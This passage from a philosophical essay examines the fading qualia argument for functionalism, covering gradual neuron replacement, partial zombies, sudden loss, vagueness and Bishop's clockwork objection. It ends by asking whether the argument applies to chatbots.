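He illustrates this with mental arithmetic. Someone with an intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and is aware that she didn't need to carry a 1. If you removed the parts of her brain that deal with the units, the rest would still work out that 2_ plus 4_ equals 6_ and register that there was no 1 to carry. It would believe it had added a pair of two-digit numbers, but it would know nothing about 3 plus 5 being 8. If she said the answer aloud, the "eight" would have to come from the signals at the cut edge. Mallah thinks the same would happen with vision. If you removed the visual system but left the part of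 the brain that forms beliefs about experience, that part would wrongly believe that it was seeing.

Mallah is a functionalist who finds zombies implausible. He accepts the fading argument's conclusion but thinks the argument is bad. He thinks people find it convincing because they picture a single "mind's eye" that looks over all of a person's experience and would spot a gap. He also shows how committed opponents of functionalism could use his example to argue that only the biological part of a half-replaced brain is conscious, so that experience shrinks during the operation without growing faint. The patient might lose all visual experience, without a stage of seeing pale pink, and still have a vivid headache and a vivid smell of popcorn.

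A functionalist can explain why the partial brain is blind and the patient with the artificial cortex isn't. In the partial brain, nothing does the job of the visual system. The signals merely happen to be right, and if you held up a banana instead of a strawberry, only another coincidence would make them right again. The artificial cortex would respond to the banana. (Mallah needs this distinction as well, to answer an argument by Mark Bishop that a machine replaying a fixed sequence of states would be as conscious as one that could respond to something new.)

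This defends functionalism, but it doesn't support the argument's appeal to what the patient would notice. The remaining neurons react in the same way whether their signals come from a living visual cortex, come from an artificial one or arise by coincidence. If the patient wouldn't notice that the visual system was missing altogether, then failing to notice an artificial one is no evidence that the patient can still see.

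The partial brain is a serious problem for Papaioannou's claim that partial zombies are self-contradictory. His message of 16 March was a reply to Standish, not Mallah, but its reasoning seems to apply here too. If nobody can be blind without any sign of it, the partial brain must still see because of a run of lucky signals, even though it has no visual system. And if we keep removing neurons, the last one would presumably have to have the whole visual experience by itself. Papaioannou could answer, as he later told Meeker, that the system notices, not the individual neurons. He could then say that most of the experience has gone because most of the system has gone. But then a brain could lose its vision while the rest of it still believes that it sees, which he said could not happen.

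Chalmers's argument is less vulnerable, because his claim is about rational beings "suffering from no functional pathology", which excludes anyone with a large hole in their brain. The same restriction excludes some real patients, such as people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see. They walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there. Their cases show that a conscious person can be wrong about something as basic as whether she can see, but not that this can happen to someone whose brain is working normally.

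### Whispering sunglasses

In 2007, Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, argued that some partial zombies are possible. *Partial Zombies, Prostheses, and a Pretty Hard Problem* gives examples involving devices that someone might actually build. A deaf person wears glasses that recognise speech and other sounds and display captions that onlookers can't see. A blind person wears sunglasses that whisper detailed descriptions of whatever is in front of her. Both behave much as if they could hear or see.

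In a later paper, *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert names the blind woman Alice and the deaf man Bob, and describes their lives more fully. Alice greets a friend and asks if the friend has a new hairdo. Schubert says she needn't be lying, since she may think of the sunglasses as a new way of seeing. Captioning glasses much like Bob's are already on sale.

Alice lacks visual qualia and behaves almost normally, but she isn't a partial zombie in Papaioannou's sense, because she knows what she is missing. Schubert says that someone who knew about her blindness could challenge her by asking whether she was really having visual sensations. She is also listening to sentences, so her brain is doing something quite different from a sighted person's, and functionalists would expect her experience to be different too. Schubert is arguing against a different idea, that any machine that behaves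 enough like a human must have an inner life like ours, and Alice is a good counterexample to it.

A functionalist could accept Schubert's explanation of what Alice and Bob lack. Schubert imagines implanting Bob's speech recogniser in Bob's brain and projecting the captions onto his retinas, and says Bob still wouldn't hear anything. A hearing person's brain keeps extracting words and objects from a continuous stream of sound and can go back to the stream for more detail, whereas Bob gets only the finished descriptions. This is a difference in how the information is organised, and it would remain if Bob's implant were made of living cells.

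Schubert also mentions people with blindsight, who can push a card into a slanted slot while saying they can't see it. They come closer than anyone else to being partial zombies, but they perform far worse than sighted people and say they are blind. This fits Chalmers's view that people who lose experience lose abilities with it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who lost an experience without losing any abilities would never complain to a doctor, so we would never hear about the case.

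### Whether to believe the patient

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed actually carrying out gradual replacement to test whether chips support consciousness. Surgeons would replace your brain with chips one small part at a time, asking you to introspect as they went. If some of your experience had gone, you would tell them and they would stop. If they replaced the last part and you had never noticed a loss, we could conclude that chips do support consciousness.

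Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test has an "audience problem". The people who need it are those who wouldn't believe someone with a fully silicon brain who said she was still conscious. But the last patient in the gradual series has such a brain, and the patient just before her has almost the same one. Anyone who trusts the last patient doesn't need the test, while anyone who distrusts her has no good reason to trust the others, at least in the later stages.

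They give a simplified example in which one part of the brain handles introspection by sending queries to other regions, one of which normally produces the feeling of thirst. Surgeons replace the thirst region with a chip that does the same processing. When the introspective part sends its query, it gets the usual reply, and the patient sincerely concludes that she still feels thirsty. She would conclude this whether or not the chip felt anything. Any chip that did its job properly would have this effect, even if nobody designed it to deceive her.

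Unlike Schneider, who doesn't assume that the chips will match neurons in every detail, Papaioannou assumes a perfect match in every effect on the rest of the brain, which gives the patient even less chance of noticing a loss. Schwitzgebel says in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that gradual replacement is exactly the kind of situation in which we should expect introspection to fail. He makes the same point in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious* (2025), where he notes that Block has argued for it too. He thinks introspection can reliably tell you that you have an intense headache, but is much less reliable about whether you constantly experience things you aren't attending to.

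Insisting that introspection can never be wrong wouldn't help Papaioannou. Some philosophers believe this because they think a genuine judgement about a feeling contains the feeling itself. But Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that a sceptic who holds this view can doubt whether the patient is introspecting at all or just producing the words.

Papaioannou has an answer, because he never relied on the patient's word. He knew she would say everything was fine, since that follows from how he set up the case. If the usual signal from the thirst region doesn't show that she is thirsty, it is fair to ask why it should show that you are, since the introspective part of your brain also has only the signals it receives to go on.

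Schwitzgebel could say that in your case the signals come from the right source. Your reports of experience are like the readings of a car's fuel gauge, which you can normally trust. One night a mechanic replaces the engine and petrol tank with an electric motor and battery, and wires the gauge to read "full" when the battery is charged. The car drives as before. The gauge is now wrong if "full" means full of petrol, but right if it means that the car has enough energy for a long drive. If it is wrong, you can't discover this by looking at it. People who think experience requires living neurons believe it is like petrol, while functionalists believe it is like energy. The patient's reports would be the same in either case, so they can't show which side is right.

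But you can check for petrol by opening the tank. If experience is like petrol, neither an eyesight test nor your certainty that you can see shows that you aren't a partial zombie. You would need a surgeon to look at what your visual cortex is made of to be sure that you can see.

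## Sudden loss, altered experience and the reach of the conclusion

Even if experience can't fade, it might disappear all at once. The patient would see, hear and smell as well as ever until the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, and from then on she would be a complete zombie. She would never be a partial zombie, so Papaioannou's objection to partial zombies wouldn't apply.

On 16 March 2010, Standish defended the possibility that replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. He had read a passage in Mallah's paper where Chalmers calls this implausible, and he didn't see why. He wrote that if you remove a network's links one by one, you eventually remove one that disconnects it.

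Suppose that six people pass messages only to their friends. A, B and C are all friends with one another, and so are D, E and F. Two more friendships join the groups, B with E and C with D. A and B fall out, but they can still reach each other through C. D and F fall out, but they can go through E. Then C and D fall out, and messages between the groups go through B and E. Everyone can still reach the other five. When B and E fall out too, each person can reach only two others. Backup connections only postpone the break, though John Mikes, who joined the thread, thought that they would keep a brain from depending on one neuron. The two friendships between the groups backed each other up, but the groups would split when the second one ended, whichever it was.

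This is a good answer to Chalmers's objection that sudden loss would need a jump in the laws of nature, since the rules for passing messages are the same before and after the fourth quarrel. But a quarrel blocks messages, and replacing a neuron doesn't. For the comparison to work, consciousness would have to depend on an unbroken network of living cells, in which an artificial neuron counts as a gap even though it passes on every signal. Someone could believe that, but they would have to explain why it matters what carries the signal.

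Anyone who accepts sudden loss also concedes a lot to Papaioannou. Suppose the surgeons start with the visual cortex, and experience disappears only when they have replaced 60% of the brain. Until then, the patient has normal visual experience, even once her visual cortex contains no living cells. Allsop can't accept that if he thinks redness belongs to a particular chemical in that tissue. If he says instead that her visual experience disappears while the surgeons are replacing the visual cortex, she is a partial zombie after all.

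Chalmers had another objection to sudden loss. If replacing a single neuron could end experience, surgeons could install a switch between the neuron and its replacement and turn experience on and off. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, is less troubled. He notes that ordinary experience may already come in separate frames, and that nobody would notice the gaps because nobody would be "there" during them.

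### Down to one particle

Papaioannou replied to Standish that a neuron also has parts, which surgeons could replace one at a time. Experience couldn't fade during this smaller operation either, because a patient whose experience was fading would be a partial zombie. So it would have to vanish when the surgeons replaced a single indivisible component. Papaioannou asked whether Standish would accept that "a single subatomic particle in your brain" could make the difference between consciousness and zombiehood.

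This regress needs a substitute at every level, meaning something of a different kind with the same effects. Proteins could have substitutes, like the redesigned receptors in the glutamate example. An electron has no substitute, because another electron would be identical and nothing else behaves like one. Atoms are also hard to substitute. A heavier isotope of carbon can usually replace the ordinary one, but it is still carbon, and a silicon atom in the same place would form different bonds. The regress therefore stops at about the level of molecules.

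The regress might not even start. A neuron that is half cell and half chip would have to stay alive and keep working, and perhaps nobody could build one. The smallest possible swap would then be a whole neuron, and experience would depend on one neuron among roughly 86 billion, which is the possibility Standish raised.

He could also answer yes and accept that a single replacement ends all experience at once. If you load a camel one atom at a time, some atom will be the one that breaks its back, and this is no reason to doubt that backs break. But the load was already bending the camel's spine before the last atom was added, and nothing comparable builds up during the replacement, since every signal is normal. On this answer, the growing share of artificial material makes no difference to anything until it abolishes all experience.

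Mogensen discusses Sebastián and Martínez's attempt to describe how a small change could have such a large effect. In their model, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. When *L* is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that level drops to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, vividness can only settle at zero, so experience disappears suddenly.

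Mogensen objects that we have no reason to think vividness follows this equation, and that *H* still passes through every value as it falls. The model also doesn't avoid fading, because the patient's experience has already lost 29% of its vividness before the sudden drop. If the replacement preserves function, she couldn't have reported that loss.

So sudden loss is arbitrary and hard to believe, but Papaioannou hasn't shown that it is contradictory. His argument from the definition of consciousness was about a conscious person who is wrong about what she experiences. It doesn't apply to a complete zombie, because there is no conscious person to be wrong. He has to appeal to implausibility against sudden loss, as Chalmers does throughout his own argument.

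### The bronze that turns to gold

Mogensen thinks sudden and gradual loss aren't the only possibilities. He imagines a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. By the end it isn't a bronze, and somewhere in the middle there is no fact about whether it is one, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

Suppose that watching the basketball game is a certain pattern of brain activity, in the way that water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe sees bright red uniforms. He certainly doesn't see pink ones, since that would take a different pattern.

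Under supervaluationism, one theory of vagueness, we consider every reasonable way of drawing the line. Suppose people could reasonably stop calling the thing in Joe's head a brain anywhere between 40% and 60% silicon. At 45%, it is still a brain on three quarters of the possible lines, so "Joe sees bright red" is three-quarters true. At 55%, the sentence is one-quarter true. "Joe sees pink" is false wherever we draw the line. Joe is therefore never definitely having an experience that he is wrong about, and he never goes from definitely seeing at one stage to definitely not seeing at the next.

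Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, Joe's experience would end suddenly, but Mogensen argues that this wouldn't be so strange. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter. The last legible copy still describes bright yellow socks, and after that there is no sentence. Perhaps whatever carries Joe's experience can wear away like the pencil marks while the uniforms still look just as red to him.

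If the surgeons replaced only Joe's visual system, he would still have plenty of living brain for hearing and smelling, so it seems that he would be blind without knowing it. This would be a problem for Mogensen, who avoids it by assuming *neural holism*, the view that each part of the pattern is conscious only as part of a whole that spans the brain. Joe then sees as well as hears if the whole still counts as brain activity, and otherwise experiences nothing.

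Mogensen could accept Papaioannou's steps A to C. He could even accept D, which describes what would happen if the old part were essential for qualia, because on his view no single part is essential. The partial zombie considered in step E would then not arise. But it doesn't follow that the whole brain could be made of something else. No single piece of bronze is essential to a bronze statue, yet a bronze statue can't be made entirely of gold. The five-line version leaves this gap open, while Chalmers's long series, which goes all the way to Robot, at least addresses it.

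Mogensen's way of avoiding the conclusion doesn't help everyone who rejects functionalism. It implies that a person with an artificial visual cortex and an otherwise living brain would really see, as Papaioannou argues. He would also be right about glutamate, since a brain with a substitute for one chemical is still clearly a brain. And it would be odd if the same chips helped a person to see only while enough of the rest of her brain was alive.

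Mogensen's argument also requires states in which it is neither true nor false that someone is experiencing anything. Borderline experience is much harder to picture than borderline baldness, and Chalmers and Searle both think there are no such cases. Schwitzgebel regards the question as open. Mogensen's best argument is that humans evolved from single cells by tiny steps, and it is hard to believe that consciousness began at just one of them.

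Holism is also controversial, though Chalmers cannot easily object to it because he accepts a version of it. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If he is right, holism is doubtful, but so is the assumption that people can reliably report what they experience, because that local activity may never reach the parts of the brain that produce reports.

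### A tiny alien in the visual cortex

Pierz's alien computer talks like a human but has qualia that no human has imagined. The example raises a different worry, that a replacement might preserve experience but alter it. Pierz compared the alien machine to a modern PC emulating a TRS-80, a home computer from the 1970s. He granted that half-faded qualia may be absurd, but thought Chalmers could show only that the machine has some qualia or other. He also wondered what would happen to a person with a piece of this technology in her head. Her consciousness might expand without her being able to tell, or the extra qualia might somehow stay inside the prosthesis.

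Papaioannou answered that if the alien computer reproduces human behaviour, it will reproduce human qualia too. This claim is stronger than his argument supports. Suppose that the prosthesis replaces part of the visual cortex and contains a tiny alien who works out what signals the missing tissue would have sent. The other neurons get the right signals, so by Papaioannou's reasoning the owner sees normally. But the alien also has experiences of its own, such as boredom, and the argument doesn't rule these out.

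Suppose the prosthesis grows until the alien runs the whole body. In Chalmers's series, the chips preserve the causal pattern that made up the patient's beliefs, so someone would always be badly mistaken if her experience had faded. The alien produces her words by thinking about her, much as a biographer might, without preserving that pattern. Her beliefs can therefore disappear along with her experience, so that nobody is left to be mistaken.

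The match must therefore include what goes on inside. Papaioannou had already told Weinberg that an actor starts from the behaviour he wants, while the surgeon starts from the parts. The alien works like the actor. Without this distinction, the argument would lead to behaviourism, the view that anything that acts like you feels what you feel.

The argument doesn't establish how fine-grained the match between the original brain and its replacement must be. Chalmers guesses that they must match at the level of single neurons. Papaioannou was willing to replace the whole of Wernicke's area with a robotic device, as long as the device affected the surrounding tissue in the same way. If surgeons did this to every region, the final brain would match the original only at the level of regions. Papaioannou seems committed to saying that its owner would feel the same as before, but Chalmers isn't,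 because the two brains would differ at the level of neurons.

Papaioannou's suggestion that his reds and greens might swap every Wednesday raises the same worry about colours. Chalmers takes such swaps more seriously. In his "dancing qualia" thought experiment, he supposes that a silicon copy of your visual system would make strawberries look blue. Surgeons install the copy beside the original, with a switch between them. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the strawberry in front of you looks red, then blue, then red again, but you notice nothing, because both systems send the rest of your brain the same signals. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept, so he concludes that the copy would also make strawberries look red.

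Papaioannou's Wednesdays are a slow version of this dance. He says he wouldn't care about them, but that isn't enough for a functionalist. If his reds and greens really swap while his brain keeps the same organisation, then organisation doesn't determine what he experiences. If he means that nothing really changes on Wednesdays, functionalism is safe, but he is then assuming that unnoticeable differences in experience don't exist, which the zombie migraine already made hard to believe.

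Chalmers used to think that the dancing argument was stronger than the fading one, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind. The change seems right, since a person with swapped colours is far less deluded than Joe. So we have better reason to think that a duplicate of your brain would have experiences than to think that its red would look like yours.

### Clockwork and luck

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, the computer scientist Bishop (2002) uses gradual replacement to argue against functionalism. He borrows a machine from Alan Turing, a wheel that moves through three positions, one each second, unless someone applies a brake. A lamp comes on in the third position. If nobody applies the brake during a run, removing it beforehand would not change the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's milometer can also stand in for the wheel. If readings 1 and 4 count as position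 one, 2 and 5 as position two, and 3 and 6 as position three, the milometer goes through the same sequence.

Bishop does the same thing to a robot that supposedly has experiences. As the robot looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour, Bishop deletes every branch of its program that it doesn't take. Each deletion removes only steps that were never going to run, so he thinks it can't make the red any less bright. But the robot ends up going through a fixed series of states, and a rock goes through the same series if its states are labelled the right way, so if the robot sees red, the rock does too. Bishop concludes that functionalism implies that far too many things have experience.

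Chalmers replies, in a passage Mallah quotes, that the deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. What you believe depends partly on what you would do if things were different, and a clockwork robot would do the same thing whatever happened. The fading argument assumes that beliefs survive, so it doesn't apply. Bishop counters that a robot whose camera has jammed on a picture of a red square can't respond to what is in front of it either, and its experience presumably continues. Chalmers answers that this robot is like a blind person, because its camera is stuck but it can still think.

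That is a good defence when the whole robot becomes clockwork. Mallah points out that it is weaker if the deletions affect only, say, the visual system and spare the parts that form beliefs. The robot would still believe that it could see. Functionalists must then say either that a visual system replaying a fixed sequence is enough for sight, or that the robot is blind and doesn't know it, like Mallah's partial brain. Papaioannou wouldn't accept the clockwork part as a proper replacement, because it would respond wrongly if someone held up a banana. But if the clockwork part makes the robot blind without its knowing, then undetected blindness isn't self-contradictory.

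The same problem arises for real neurons. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording a brain's activity and playing it back. They note that researchers already trigger spikes at will in single neurons and small networks.

Chance could produce the right firing pattern just as a recording could. In May 2015 Resch asked Bruno Marchal, another member of the Everything List, about a visual cortex whose neurons fire at random but happen to fire as they would for someone looking at an apple. For a hundred neurons, over one second divided into hundredths, this is like correctly guessing ten thousand coin tosses. Resch had thought it ridiculous that anyone could go blind and be unable to think so, but now he seemed to have found an example. Marchal answered that consciousness belongs to abstract computations and never to physical activity, whether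 or not that activity is lucky.

Papaioannou had commented on similar arguments two months earlier, in a thread about Marchal's version of them. LizR (2015), in *The MGA revisited*, asked whether the idea was to show that a recording is as conscious as the original calculation. Another member described a computer made of ping-pong balls rolling through switches. Papaioannou accepted that such a computer could have a mind, which he thought no more absurd than a mind made of "little bags of water". He said the arguments about recordings and rocks were more radical. If they work, you have to give up either computationalism or the idea that consciousness depends on physical activity.

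In October 2013 he had seemed ready to give up the idea that physical activity was necessary. He told Pierz that if a computer could replace his brain, the computation would be enough and the computer wasn't really needed. He thought the case for functionalism would still hold, because Chalmers's argument doesn't require matter to be fundamental.

Meeker offered a less drastic answer in the 2015 thread. He wrote that being conscious means being conscious *of* something, and that a recording doesn't interact with our world. This answer suits functionalists better, since they already care about how a system would respond to inputs, such as the sight of a banana.

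### Which machines the argument covers

In *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism*, Gao (2026) reverses the procedure, gradually replacing the parts of a silicon system with biological neurons. Gao argues that preserving functional organisation doesn't give optimists about mind uploading the guarantee they want.

Papaioannou's reasoning also works in reverse, from a silicon system to a brain, because the half-and-half stages are the same. If none of them can be a partial zombie, and experience can't appear suddenly, then the silicon system and the brain are alike in experience. Someone who assumed that the silicon system felt nothing could therefore conclude that the brain feels nothing either. We reject this conclusion because we have brains and know that they feel something. So the argument applies to a machine only if a series of swaps that preserve function connects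 the machine to a brain.

A brain made of artificial neurons, each affecting its neighbours as the original did, meets this condition. It is less clear whether an ordinary computer simulating the whole brain does. You could try to turn the first into the second by merging the artificial neurons two at a time, until one processor does all their jobs in turn. The pattern of causes and effects among the neurons would then exist only in the program. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend the theory that consciousness is integrated information, think this matters, so they hold that electronic hardware wired like a brain would be conscious but a conventional computer emulating the same brain would not. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues more generally that computation can simulate consciousness but can't produce it. Papaioannou could reply that, if these critics are right,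 the simulated patient would still be a partial zombie halfway through the merging. The reply works only if her beliefs survive in the program, which the critics needn't accept.

The argument is much harder to apply to chatbots. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. If Papaioannou is right, nobody can rule out consciousness in a machine just because it is made of silicon. But a language model learned to talk from human writing, and its engineers didn't copy the way neurons affect one another. Like the alien, it may produce the same sentences as a person for quite different reasons. To apply the argument to a chatbot, you would have to replace someone's neurons with pieces of the chatbot, one at a time, without disturbing the neighboring neurons, but no piece of a chatbot does what a neuron does.
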